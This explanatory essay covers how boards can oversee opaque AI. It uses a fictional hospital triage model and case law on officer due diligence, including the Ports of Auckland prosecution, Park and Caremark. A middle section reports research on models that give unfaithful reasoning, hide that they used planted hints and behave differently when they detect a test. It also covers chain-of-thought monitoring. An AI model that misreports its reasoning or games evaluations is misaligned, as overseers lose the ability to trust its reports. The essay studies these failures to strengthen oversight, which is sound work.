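# What a board must know to oversee safety-critical AI it cannot inspect

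## Why a board has to judge AI safety from indirect evidence

A board of directors oversees an organisation and is legally accountable for how others run it. Its members appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the strategy and the largest purchases, decide how much risk to accept, and check whether management stays within that limit. Safety is part of this work. In many countries, directors and senior executives of organisations whose activities can injure people have a legal duty to find out whether the precautions work, and courts can hold them personally liable if they fail to do so.

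Few directors can judge a weld or a drug dose by looking at it, so they rely on reports, inspections and specialists. AI is harder to oversee because the specialists cannot fully inspect it either. An AI model is opaque if nobody can reliably predict or explain its behaviour by examining its internal workings. A board that oversees an opaque model has to work from test results, records of what went wrong, the arguments of the people who built it, and outside checks. Both the company that builds the model (the developer) and the company that puts it to use (the deployer) face this problem.

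### Executives and non-executives

Executive directors sit on the board and run the company day to day, while non-executive directors only oversee management. Many non-executives have other jobs, attend a handful of meetings a year, and learn about the company mainly from papers that the executives prepare. In Britain and in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, both kinds of director owe the company the same basic duties. Safety statutes in Australia and New Zealand apply more widely, to any "officer", meaning a director, chief executive or other person with significant influence over how the organisation operates.

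A chief executive can call the emergency department, summon the supplier and order a new test the same afternoon, while a non-executive can ask for these things and visit the ward but usually sees a summary of a summary. Non-executives are useful because they did not choose the model and have less to lose by admitting that it fails, but they get most of their information from the people who did choose it.

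### One missed emergency

In a fictional example with invented figures, a hospital group buys an AI triage model, software that sorts arriving patients by urgency. The model sorts 200,000 patients a year, of whom 20,000 are true emergencies. One evening it ranks a man with asthma as routine, although he is exhausted and speaking in short phrases. For every one per cent of emergencies that the model ranks as routine, 200 people a year wait when they should not.

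A board needs to know when an AI triage tool ranks a patient too low, but the error can go unrecorded. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a qualitative study, reports that triage nurses have three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. Suppose the tool ranks a man with asthma too low. If the nurse notices his breathing and moves him up the queue, the result is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a busy nurse may well not record it. If nobody notices and he collapses an hour later, staff may blame the asthma or the crowded waiting room.

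Hospitals fail to record many events that harm patients. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department traced known cases back to the hospitals concerned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events, and 49% of the events were missing from their reporting and surveillance systems. The inspectors could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had to report 15 of 94 captured events to the authorities, and reported five. The patients left hospital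 in 2018, so AI triage did not cause these failures. Near misses, which leave no injured patient, are probably recorded even less often.

Even if someone files a report on the man with asthma, his case will be recorded as a delay in treatment if the form has no box for the model's ranking. A quality manager then has to decide what counts as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of October 2026, found rates of under-triage (ranking a patient as less urgent than he is) from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest figure may be partly due to a definition limited to harm. Averages can also hide errors. If a model ranked all 200,000 patients as routine and was right for 180,000 of them, the board paper could truthfully report 90% accuracy even though the model had missed every emergency.

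AI may be another filter on what the board sees. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera observes that companies now use AI to detect anomalies and sift internal complaints, so algorithms help determine which risks reach the board. If the hospital group uses a second model to sort its incident reports by importance, the case could fail to reach the board without anyone deciding to leave it out.

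### What the developer can see and the hospital cannot

How much an investigator can establish after an incident depends on their access to the AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three positions. The model's owner has the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), earlier versions of the weights, and the training data. A business that deploys someone else's model has its own logs, the instructions it gave the model, and the records of what the model did. An outside regulator starts with only the model's inputs and outputs.

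The developer's board can direct its staff to rerun the asthma case on stored versions of the model, watch the internal activity as it processes the case, search the training data for similar patients, and retrain the model. The hospital's board can order a search of the hospital's logs and repeat the case if the supplier still offers the same version. Anything more depends on the contract, so the board has reason to ask about access before it signs. Query access alone leaves the board in a weak position because, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains, sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. Customers may not even see the text in which a model works through a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, according to supplier documentation checked in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries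 of that text and some Anthropic models left it out by default.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, avoids part of this restriction if it can find staff who can use that access to the weights.

However, the hospital has evidence that the developer lacks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. Only the hospital knows that the man collapsed. Unless it tells the developer, the developer has at most a record of one more patient ranked as routine, which looks like the records of the 180,000 patients whose cases really were routine.

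### Why experts cannot simply look inside

The triage model is a neural network. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers can copy the weights exactly, measure the activity they produce, and alter them to observe the effect, but they cannot read the weights as rules. In an ordinary triage protocol, a clinician can find, dispute and correct a line that sends anyone breathing faster than a set rate straight to a doctor. The network has no such line, and a single unit inside it often responds to several unrelated concepts.

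Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. Researchers can extract millions of recurring patterns from a large model, match many of them to recognisable concepts, and trace some of the paths by which they influence an answer. But Barez and colleagues report that an explanation may capture one path and miss others, that most tracing methods account for only one word or word fragment at a time, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. They treat these as open problems rather than permanent barriers.

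*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested language models on triage cases, a problem close to the hospital's. It found that the models' internal activity distinguished clinical hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, but their answers lagged that internal signal by more than 50 percentage points. Of four methods for closing the gap, only one corrected more errors than it introduced, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell the board that its model represents the signs of respiratory failure, even if the model would still leave the man with asthma in the waiting room.

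Directors may find a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", more inviting because it is in plain language, but it is incomplete evidence of what drives the answer. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and then advised waiting. The study's headline finding was that the chatbot rated more than half of emergencies as less urgent than they were. But Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, showed that this figure rests on four written cases, and that on one asthma case the required answer format alone could move a model's score from 0% to 100%. Some of the mismatch between explanation and advice may therefore come from the test.

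*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other experiments that isolate the problem better. In some, researchers planted an answer in the question and then read the model's reasoning. Models usually adopted the planted answer, but two from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, another model described carrying the one, although its internal activity showed that it had partly relied on something closer to a lookup table. The review also cites a warning that planted-answer tests can overstate the problem.

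A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warn that monitoring will miss some cases and may not remain possible. A board can use written reasoning to spot possible problems more reliably than to rule them out. If the text reveals a bad reason for ranking a patient as routine, someone should follow it up, but a sensible-looking explanation doesn't establish that the model ranked the patient for good reasons.

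The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, conducted 25 expert interviews and a literature review for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* It concluded that current oversight techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on features that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text.

### Aircraft, reactors and accounts

Directors oversee many things they cannot inspect themselves. Airline directors don't examine turbine blades, but a licensed engineer can take the engine apart, find a crack with ultrasound and compare a worn part with its drawing. Physicists can calculate how a reactor core will respond as it heats up, and inspectors can check the plant against the calculation. An auditor can trace a figure in the accounts back to an invoice, or write to the bank to confirm a balance. These checks sometimes fail, but directors rely on executives, who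 rely on specialists, who rely on direct examination.

Engineers can only partly inspect and repair an opaque model. They have no drawing to compare its weights with, and they may be unable to find the faulty part and replace it. A nurse with a blind spot for asthma endangers the patients on one shift, but if a model has that blind spot, so does every copy of it, in every hospital in the group, at every hour. Copying also helps with testing, because testers can put thousands of recorded cases to an identical copy, which they could never do with the nurse.

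Opacity alone does not make a triage model unfit for use, because good evidence about its behaviour could justify using it. Doctors still lack a full account of how general anaesthetics work, yet hospital boards allow surgery and rely on trials and the monitoring of side effects. The comparison is imperfect because a supplier can replace a model overnight, while a drug's molecule stays the same from batch to batch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas no drug behaves differently because it is in a trial.

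An airline's engineer can usually explain why a part failed in a way that another engineer could check, but if directors ask why the model ranked the man as routine, the supplier may give a fluent answer that nobody can check. The board will learn more by asking how often the model makes such mistakes, how anyone would know, and what protects patients in the meantime.

### Three standards of fault

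Directors are liable for harm to a patient only if someone shows that they were at fault, and the law has more than one standard of fault.

Safety statutes such as those of Australia and New Zealand give each officer a personal duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to ensure that the organisation meets its own safety duties. Because the charge is criminal, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused failed to act as a reasonable officer would have in the same position. An officer who meant well can still fail that test.

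In a civil claim for lack of care, the court also compares the director's conduct with what the role reasonably required. The burden of proof is lighter, because the claimant only has to show that the failure is more likely than not.

Delaware directors have an oversight duty, often called the Caremark duty after a court case, to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and respond to what it reveals. Matera describes the threshold for bad faith as a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, or conscious disregard of red flags, meaning information that should prompt an officer to stop relying on reassurance and inquire. The ordinary civil burden of proof applies, but the claimant must show bad faith in the directors' state of mind, not just carelessness.

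Suppose the asthma case was lost at the triage desk and never reached the board. On Matera's account, directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appeared, so a claim of bad faith would probably fail. The claim would be stronger if the board had made no effort to set up reporting, or had ignored signs that the reporting was broken, such as an unexplained fall in alerts. A prosecutor under a safety statute would not need to show that the directors ignored anything, and could ask whether a reasonable officer who had approved a triage model for 200,000 patients a year would have made sure that news of missed emergencies could reach the board.

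## What workplace safety law requires of officers, and why some were convicted

New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 places the main duty on the organisation, which must protect its workers and anyone else its work could harm, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 44 gives officers a separate duty of due diligence. Officers who do everything reasonable officers would have done meet that duty, even if the organisation breaks the law. A court can also convict an officer without convicting the organisation.

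New Zealand's Parliament wrote section 44 after the Pike River coal mine disaster of 2010, in which 29 men died. Under the previous Act, an officer was guilty only if they had directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in the organisation's failure. A director who knew nothing about a danger had usually done none of those things. Section 44 came from Australia's model safety law, which most Australian jurisdictions have adopted. *Officer due diligence duty*, a commentary by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, describes the officer's duty as materially the same in both countries.

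Nobody can transfer a safety duty under the New Zealand Act, so the fictional hospital group could not pass its duty to the AI supplier by contract. But the Act limits the duty to what an organisation can influence and control. The group cannot retrain the supplier's model, but it can decide whether to use the model, which patients to use it for and who rechecks the rankings.

### Six reasonable steps

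Section 44 lists six things that due diligence includes. The right-hand column below applies them to the triage model.

| What an officer must take reasonable steps to do | What that could involve at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Acquire knowledge of health and safety matters and keep it up to date | Learn how triage models fail, and check again when the supplier changes the model |
| Understand the organisation's operations and their hazards | Know which patients the model sorts, who can overrule it, and what happens to an emergency patient it ranks as routine |
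| Ensure that the organisation has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control risks | Pay for enough nurses to recheck rankings, and give them the time and authority to change them |
| Ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents, hazards and risks, and for responding in time | Add the model's ranking to the incident form, and make someone responsible for reading the forms and acting on them |
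| Ensure that it has, and carries out, processes for meeting its legal duties | Make sure that the hospital consults staff about the model and notifies the regulator of serious events |
| Verify that the organisation provides and uses these resources and processes | Watch a night shift, and look up how the model ranked patients who later collapsed |

The reasonable-officer standard depends partly on the nature of the business and the officer's position in it. A hospital's chief executive would have to do more than a non-executive director who attends eight meetings a year, though the same six items apply to both.

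The prosecutor does not have to prove that the officer meant to break the law or was reckless. For the offence that carries a fine of up to NZ$300,000, the officer's failure must have exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury, but nobody has to be hurt. In *Nino's Ltd v Maritime New Zealand* (2020), an overloaded fishing boat capsized, but nobody was physically harmed. The company's only director had not known the load limit, but the High Court still upheld a starting point of NZ$120,000 for the director's fine.

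It is enough for the prosecutor to show that the officer's breach made the organisation's own breach materially more likely and so exposed people to the risk, without tracing each step from the boardroom to an accident. If the model is opaque, the prosecutor could therefore make the case without explaining why it ranked one man with asthma as routine. Evidence that the hospital had no working check on the rankings, and that a reasonable officer would have made sure it had one, might suffice.

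### A death on the night shift

Tony Gibson was chief executive of Ports of Auckland from 2011 to 2021. The company employed about 650 people, operated around the clock and handled 700,000 to 900,000 containers a year. Its lashers used metal bars and locks to secure containers to each other and to ships' decks. The port's rules prohibited anyone from coming within three container widths (about 7.3 metres) of a working crane.

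*Maritime New Zealand v Anthony Michael Gibson* (Judge Bonnar, 2024) describes a fatal accident on board a ship on 30 August 2020. Two lashers began a rotation at 2 am and asked the foreman whether to re-lash some containers that the day shift had unlashed by mistake. The foreman told them to go ahead. A crane was unloading the bays next to them. Its operator, who could not see the lashers, began to lift two containers, one of which was still locked at a corner to the container below. He realised something was wrong and stopped, but the lock failed. The container underneath fell sideways and killed Pala'amo Kalati, who was 31.

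The company pleaded guilty to two offences. The regulator, Maritime New Zealand, also prosecuted Gibson for conduct in the 15 months to the end of August 2020. It relied on two of the six items in section 44: ensuring that the port had and used suitable resources and processes, and verifying that it did. The safeguards at issue were the exclusion zone around cranes, and coordination between lashers and crane operators after the port removed a supervisory role during the pandemic.

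After a seven-week trial, Bonnar convicted Gibson over the exclusion zone and acquitted him over the pandemic change. Justice Gault dismissed Gibson's appeal on 31 March 2026 (*Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*). No further appeal is known. *Gibson v Maritime NZ*, by the law firm Russell McVeagh, describes the conviction as the first of a director or executive of a large New Zealand company under section 44.

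Before the trial, the prosecutor withdrew a third allegation, that Gibson had failed to ensure proper processes for receiving and acting on information about incidents, near misses and hazards. The court therefore did not rule on the duty in the fourth row of the table, although the evidence on verification included weak reporting at the port.

### What Gibson had done

Gibson took safety seriously as chief executive. Under him the port enlarged its safety team, hired outside auditors, gave managers safety targets, ended consecutive eight-hour shifts and introduced PortSafe, a database for safety reports. He ran 30 workshops a year to hear from staff. Once, after watching workers handle locks on containers hanging over the wharf, he started a worldwide search for a safer method. The port then installed platforms that a trainer described as one of its best safety measures. The board's chair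 ranked him in the top quarter of the many chief executives she had worked with. Kahler, the prosecution's main expert, accepted that Gibson was the type who would be at the terminal at 2 am if he thought there was a safety problem.

Some lashers on the night shift were ignoring the exclusion zone. Gibson's managers did not tell him, PortSafe did not show it, and Gault accepted that Gibson did not know.

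Gault also thought that the prosecution had understated Gibson's record, and that the trial judge would have been wrong to treat it as irrelevant. But Gibson could have taken many reasonable steps and still failed to take others that a reasonable officer would have taken. His own lawyer conceded that acting reasonably for the most part does not excuse acting unreasonably elsewhere. The chief executive of a hospital group could likewise be guilty over the triage model even if the group had an excellent infection-control programme and a well-funded safety team, and the nurses liked the chief executive.

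### What he had not checked

The trial judge distinguished work as planned from work as actually done. The port's plan included an exclusion zone, but its documents were confusing. Training assessment forms mentioned the three-container rule, the training manuals did not, and workers understood the rule differently. There was significant non-compliance on the night shift, caused by social pressure within the crew rather than pressure from the company to work faster.

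Supervisors at the port checked on lashers at least once or twice each shift, and Gibson had set targets to increase safety observations. His June 2020 report to the board recorded 13 day-shift and eight night-shift observations of lashing in May, out of 114 by day and 89 by night across all kinds of work. These counts are lead indicators, measures of preventive activity that are available before anyone gets hurt, but they do not show how often lashers stood too close to a crane. Witnesses accepted that the supervisors' checks were not effective, and Gault found that the port had too few lead indicators and could not adequately monitor what happened at night.

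In fairness to Gibson, the same June report, issued less than three months before Kalati died, announced random, surprise observations of lashing at night and a plan to collect data on the scale of the problem.

Gibson was guilty even though he did not know about the lashers and had people whose job was to know, in part because several of the warnings he had received were about the quality of the port's information. After a straddle-carrier driver died in 2018, he was on notice that the port had trouble monitoring how work was actually done. In March 2019, shortly before the period covered by the charge, the board received a report on load handling that included a table of incidents, near misses and non-compliance, with a caveat that the figures probably did not reflect actual events because staff reported too little. The port's detailed analyses of its most serious risks, including falling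 loads, were inadequate and late.

Lander, the manager who ran stevedoring, had also proposed a remedy in 2019. He suggested putting the workforce into crews, each with a leader who could observe the work day and night. His superiors turned him down without telling Gibson. Later that year Gibson supported a smaller trial of the idea. The port declined a second formal proposal in mid-2020, and Gibson must have known about that one. Lander then sent trainers to work on the night shift that July, but the initiative did not last. Gault thought Gibson should have known that it had stalled and asked why.

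According to the judgment, Gibson was entitled to take expert advice on whether the exclusion-zone policy was a good one, but this did not mean that anyone had advised him that workers always followed it. Gault added that Gibson could not reasonably have relied on such advice unless it had a proper basis. Suppose the head of the emergency department tells a hospital's board that nurses review every ranking its AI model makes. Even if she is sincere, the directors need to know whether she is relying on a sample of cases, on software logs showing how long each review took, or on the fact that the procedure requires it.

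Gibson had also known for years that the port should look for hard controls, which do not depend on people following a rule. The port had considered using location technology to keep lashers away from cranes. Gault did not suggest that the port should have installed it. But after the death, the port quickly introduced hard controls that needed no new technology, which made it difficult to argue that such controls had been unavailable before.

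Bonnar fined Gibson NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards prosecution costs. Gault thought Bonnar had somewhat overstated Gibson's culpability but left both sums unchanged. He found an ongoing failure in relation to a known critical risk, and more than a minor departure from what the law expected of someone in that job, but he did not find wilful blindness or gross negligence.

The regulator charged none of the port's directors, so the case neither settles what they should have done nor clears them. The March 2019 report went to the board. The directors examined load handling in depth at their June 2019 meeting, but the minutes record only one substantive comment, that outside stevedoring firms were not reporting enough. Kahler testified that the board was not asking the right questions. A defence expert suggested that verification should fall mainly to directors, because a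 chief executive is too close to the work to be objective. Gault agreed that the board has an important role and that a chief executive cannot verify his own work, but rejected the suggestion as a general rule because checking on operations is also management's job.

### If everyone else does the same

Gibson's lawyers argued that he had done at least as much as other chief executives, and two defence witnesses supported them. The prosecutor offered no evidence of how any other port in New Zealand checked that workers stayed clear of cranes.

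The trial judge had held that he did not need to know what comparable officers were doing, because a whole industry's standards might be inadequate. Gault agreed that common practice could not decide the matter but thought the judge had discounted it too quickly, since it can help to show what a reasonable officer would have done. That left the prosecution relying heavily on Kahler, an Australian accident investigator who had mainly reviewed documents. Gault acknowledged that it was hard to see how a court could be sure of guilt unless Kahler was qualified to say what a reasonable person in Gibson's position would have done, but he concluded that Kahler was qualified.

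On the pandemic charge, by contrast, Kahler could not say how New Zealand businesses generally managed changes to their procedures. Bonnar found no evidence that the port's practice differed significantly from theirs, and acquitted.

### Why two Australian officers were acquitted

In *SafeWork NSW v Doble* (2024), the District Court of New South Wales acquitted an officer who had relied on his chief health and safety adviser. In *Guilfoyle v Walshaw* (2024), a Queensland magistrates court acquitted a managing director who had relied on an operations manager responsible for safety. Gibson's lawyers argued from these decisions that an officer of a sizeable company cannot know everything that happens in it and may delegate safety work. They also argued that regular meetings with knowledgeable staff, an active interest in safety and a willingness to pay for it are all evidence of diligence, and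 that the prosecutor must prove that relying on those staff was unreasonable. Gault broadly accepted these statements, though he declined to call them all principles.

Most of that describes Gibson too. He met his managers every week, took a close interest in safety, had a specialist team and never withheld money, so those habits cannot explain why he was convicted and the other two men were acquitted. The better explanation is that Gibson's prosecutor proved he had reasons to doubt the port's information about how work was actually done, and called a witness who could identify what a reasonable chief executive would have done about it. In *Doble*, according to Maritime New Zealand, the prosecutor had not properly spelled out the officer's failures, which were said to include misplaced trust in the compliance manager and too little challenge to what he was told. Bonnar accepted that criticism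 and found the acquittal hard to reconcile with the facts. Gault regarded the debate about whether the Australian courts were wrong as a distraction, and did not think his own decision was inconsistent with theirs.

Reliance was reasonable, then, when the adviser was competent and it was their job to know, the officer kept in touch with them, and nobody proved that the officer had good reason to question the advice. A hospital director can meet the first two conditions by asking a capable chief medical officer for regular briefings on the model. The third depends on what other information the director has received, such as an audit finding that incident forms were incomplete or a note in a board paper that nobody records overrides.

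Directors cannot lower the standard they are held to by not asking questions, though some may think that is safer. Gibson's lawyers complained that the trial judge had held his hands-on approach against him. Gault replied that it would defeat the purpose of the Act if a remote chief executive could escape responsibility while an engaged one in the same job was held to a higher standard. The hospital's chief executive would therefore face the same standard even if they stayed away from the emergency department.

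### American officers can be guilty without knowing

The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which developed from US federal food and drug law, is harsher but applies more narrowly. Under it, a court can convict an officer of a misdemeanour without proof that the officer knew about the violation or took part in it.

The doctrine began with Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The majority reasoned that Congress had put the burden on people in a position to protect the public, even if they were unaware of wrongdoing, because the public could not protect itself.

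*United States v. Park* (1975) is closer to Gibson's case. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. A senior colleague told Park that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it, and Park believed he could do nothing more constructive. A second inspection found rodents again. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction, for which he was fined US$250. It was enough that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

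The penalties can include prison. After eggs from their Iowa business caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack and Peter DeCoster pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. They argued that prison was unconstitutional for people who had not known the eggs were contaminated. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld their three-month sentences by two votes to one.

The New Zealand prosecutor had to prove that Gibson fell below the standard of a reasonable officer. In the United States, the case against Park relied largely on his authority over the warehouse. The same food and drug statute also covers medical devices. If US regulators treated the triage model as a device, and the developer sold it adulterated or misbranded, the developer's executives could be liable even if they did not know of the fault. The doctrine would not apply to every other use of the model.

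### The law is changing in New Zealand and New South Wales

New Zealand has since rewritten section 44 through an amending Act that received Royal Assent in July 2026. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 April 2027. According to Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law*, an officer's duty will cover only the governance role, not any separate operational role in the same organisation. The New Zealand Government's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill*, as introduced, also made the open list of due diligence steps exhaustive. Its explanatory note gives chief executives as an example of officers whose duties had been unclear because they also hold other roles.

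It is unclear whether Gibson would have been acquitted under the new wording. Gault saw no clear line between governance and management in the old section, and a chief executive in Gibson's position could now argue that following up a stalled staffing proposal was management. The prosecutor could reply that officers must still verify that the business is using its resources and processes, which WorkSafe, the main safety regulator, confirms in *Understanding the changes to health and safety law*. Anderson Lloyd's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026* (2026) says the change may make little practical difference for directors of large organisations. The hospital's non-executives have no operational role to separate from their governance role.

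Under another amendment, which could matter more to a hospital, an organisation that complies with a different law's requirements for managing a risk will count as having met the equivalent duty under the safety Act. If medical-device or health-service rules covered the risk that a triage model misses emergencies, the hospital could answer a prosecution by showing that it had complied with those rules.

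The amendments may not last. Before the November 2026 election, Labour promised to repeal them if it won. New Zealand First had supported them with reservations and wanted to revisit parts of them whatever the result.

New South Wales has dealt with AI at work more directly. Its law on digital work systems, which the state government introduced as a bill in November 2025, covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms that allocate work. An employer must consider whether such a system creates unreasonable workloads, excessive monitoring or discriminatory decisions. The law protects workers and does not set a standard for patient care. It could still cover a triage model, because a model that ranks patients by urgency also determines what the nurses do next. Officers' due diligence extends to the organisation's new duties under this law.

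### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Gibson* applies well to the human side of AI triage. A hospital's policy may require a nurse to review every ranking, but at 2 am, with a full waiting room, the nurse may accept the model's answer with one click, and a colleague who questions too many rankings may face pressure for slowing everyone down. A director can check for this as Gibson could have checked lashing, by having someone independent watch the work at night and comparing what they see with the policy.

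The hospital could also install hard controls that do not depend on anyone remembering a rule, such as the barriers and locks that keep people away from machinery. For example, its software could send any patient with a dangerously low oxygen level straight to a nurse, whatever the model's ranking.

The model's own errors are harder to observe. Anyone on the ship's deck could have seen a lasher standing too close to a crane, but someone who sees a patient sit down in the waiting room can't tell just by watching whether he should be there. Random checks do not help much either. Suppose the model ranks 1% of emergencies as routine, which on the hospital's invented figures is one patient in every 1,000. If a checker reviewed eight patients chosen at random, the same number as the port's night-time lashing observations in May 2020, the chance of finding a missed emergency would be 1 − 0.999⁸,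 or about 0.8%. With 203 patients, equal to all the port's observations that month, it would be about 18%. The hospital would learn more by looking up how the model had ranked patients who collapsed or went to intensive care.

Hindsight is a serious objection to convictions like Gibson's. After a container has killed someone, a rejected staffing proposal looks like a missed chance to prevent the death, but a chief executive sees many proposals and cannot pursue them all. Professor Dekker, a safety scientist, gave evidence for the defence on this danger. Gault accepted the point and cited a decision in which the Supreme Court recognised that bad outcomes look more predictable afterwards than they were, that reasonable decisions can turn out badly, and that there is often more than one reasonable course. He therefore asked what a reasonable officer would have done in the circumstances at the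 time. Much of the evidence against Gibson predated the death, including the earlier fatality, the caveat in the board report and the port's own designation of load handling as a critical risk.

That answer is good but incomplete. Kahler seemed to accept that with another six months of progress the accident might not have happened, and it is hard to say when steady but slow improvement becomes a breach. This is harder still with a new technology, because directors could fairly say that nobody could have predicted that this model would fail with this kind of asthma patient. But the duty to verify does not depend on predicting the particular failure. A reasonable director who knows that the model will sometimes miss emergencies can ask, before anyone is hurt, how the hospital would find out about them.

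A prosecutor would also lack a definite limit like the port's distance of three container widths, because no rule in the safety Act fixes how many missed emergencies are too many. There is little settled practice for overseeing triage models, so the defence could argue that the hospital's board was doing as much as anyone, as Gibson's witnesses said of him. The prosecutor would need an expert to explain what a reasonable director would have done. A court might not convict without one, as the acquittal on the pandemic charge shows. Such an expert might be easier to find for familiar parts of the job, such as staffing, incident reporting and checks on the night shift, than for testing the model.

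For a laboratory that builds advanced models, work as done means what its staff do before and after a release. A policy might require a safety test on every new version, but engineers under a deadline might test a nearly identical earlier one and carry over the result. Directors could check for this without understanding the model's weights, by having someone compare the version in the test records with the version shipped. A workplace safety statute may not cover harm to a distant customer's patients. The New Zealand Act places duties on businesses that design, make or supply equipment for workplaces, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an AI model counts as equipment.

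## What shareholders must prove when a board fails to oversee safety

In Delaware, shareholders usually take directors to court over failed oversight, rather than safety regulators. They must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. That is more than the New Zealand prosecutor had to prove against Tony Gibson, which was only that he fell short of the standard of a reasonable chief executive.

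This law would apply to the fictional hospital group only if it were a Delaware company with shareholders. Many real hospital groups are charities and have no shareholders, but suppose this one does.

### Who sues, and who gets the money

An oversight claim is usually a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf for harm they did to it. Any money recovered goes to the company. Suppose the triage model misses so many emergencies that the hospital group pays large settlements to patients and loses an important contract. A shareholder could sue the directors to recover those losses for the group. The man with asthma would get none of that money and would have to bring his own claim.

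Boards normally decide whether a company sues anyone. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must therefore ask the board to bring the case (lawyers call this making a demand) or explain why asking would be futile. The usual explanation is that most of the directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. Naming them as defendants isn't enough to prove this, since any shareholder could do that. The complaint must give specific facts suggesting that most of the board faces a substantial likelihood of liability, and the judge considers this separately for each claim and each director.

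Before the lawsuit has properly begun, the shareholder therefore needs detailed evidence of what the directors knew. Section 220 of Delaware's company statute lets shareholders request some of the company's records. The legislature narrowed that access in 2025, so formal papers such as board minutes now matter more. According to Yim, Cohen and Weiden in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, judges used to dismiss almost every oversight claim at this early stage. More claims have survived in recent years.

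### Two ways to show bad faith

The oversight duty takes its name from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), Chancellor Allen, who decided the case, called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways to prove a breach. A shareholder can show that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or that they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring red flags.

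In the most extreme cases, directors deliberately have the company break the law for profit. Shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, alleged that its dominant chief executive knowingly broke mine-safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. In 2011 a Delaware judge found it reasonably conceivable that the company's leaders had made breaking the law part of how they ran the business.

Even gross negligence is not enough for any of these claims, although Delaware company law defines it as something close to recklessness. The distinction affects whether directors pay damages, because a Delaware company's charter can shield them from paying for carelessness but not for bad faith.

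### Blue Bell's board and the listeria outbreak

In 2015, three people died in an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream. The company recalled all its products, shut down production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and officers. The Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court that hears such cases, dismissed his claims, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived them in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

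*Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived* (Pusey, 2019) reports that the judges found Marchand had given enough detail to infer that the board had no system at all for monitoring food safety. Food safety is one of the most important risks for a company that sells only ice cream, and lawyers now call a risk this central "mission-critical". StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case summary for students, lists five positive listeria tests at the company in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board first discussed the problem in February 2015, two days after a limited recall began.

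The directors' side argued that Blue Bell had followed federal food-safety rules. According to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019), the court answered that this showed, at best, that management was nominally complying, not that the board itself had any way to monitor food safety. Similarly, the hospital's directors could not rely solely on a certificate that the triage model met medical-device rules. They would also need a way to learn of missed emergencies.

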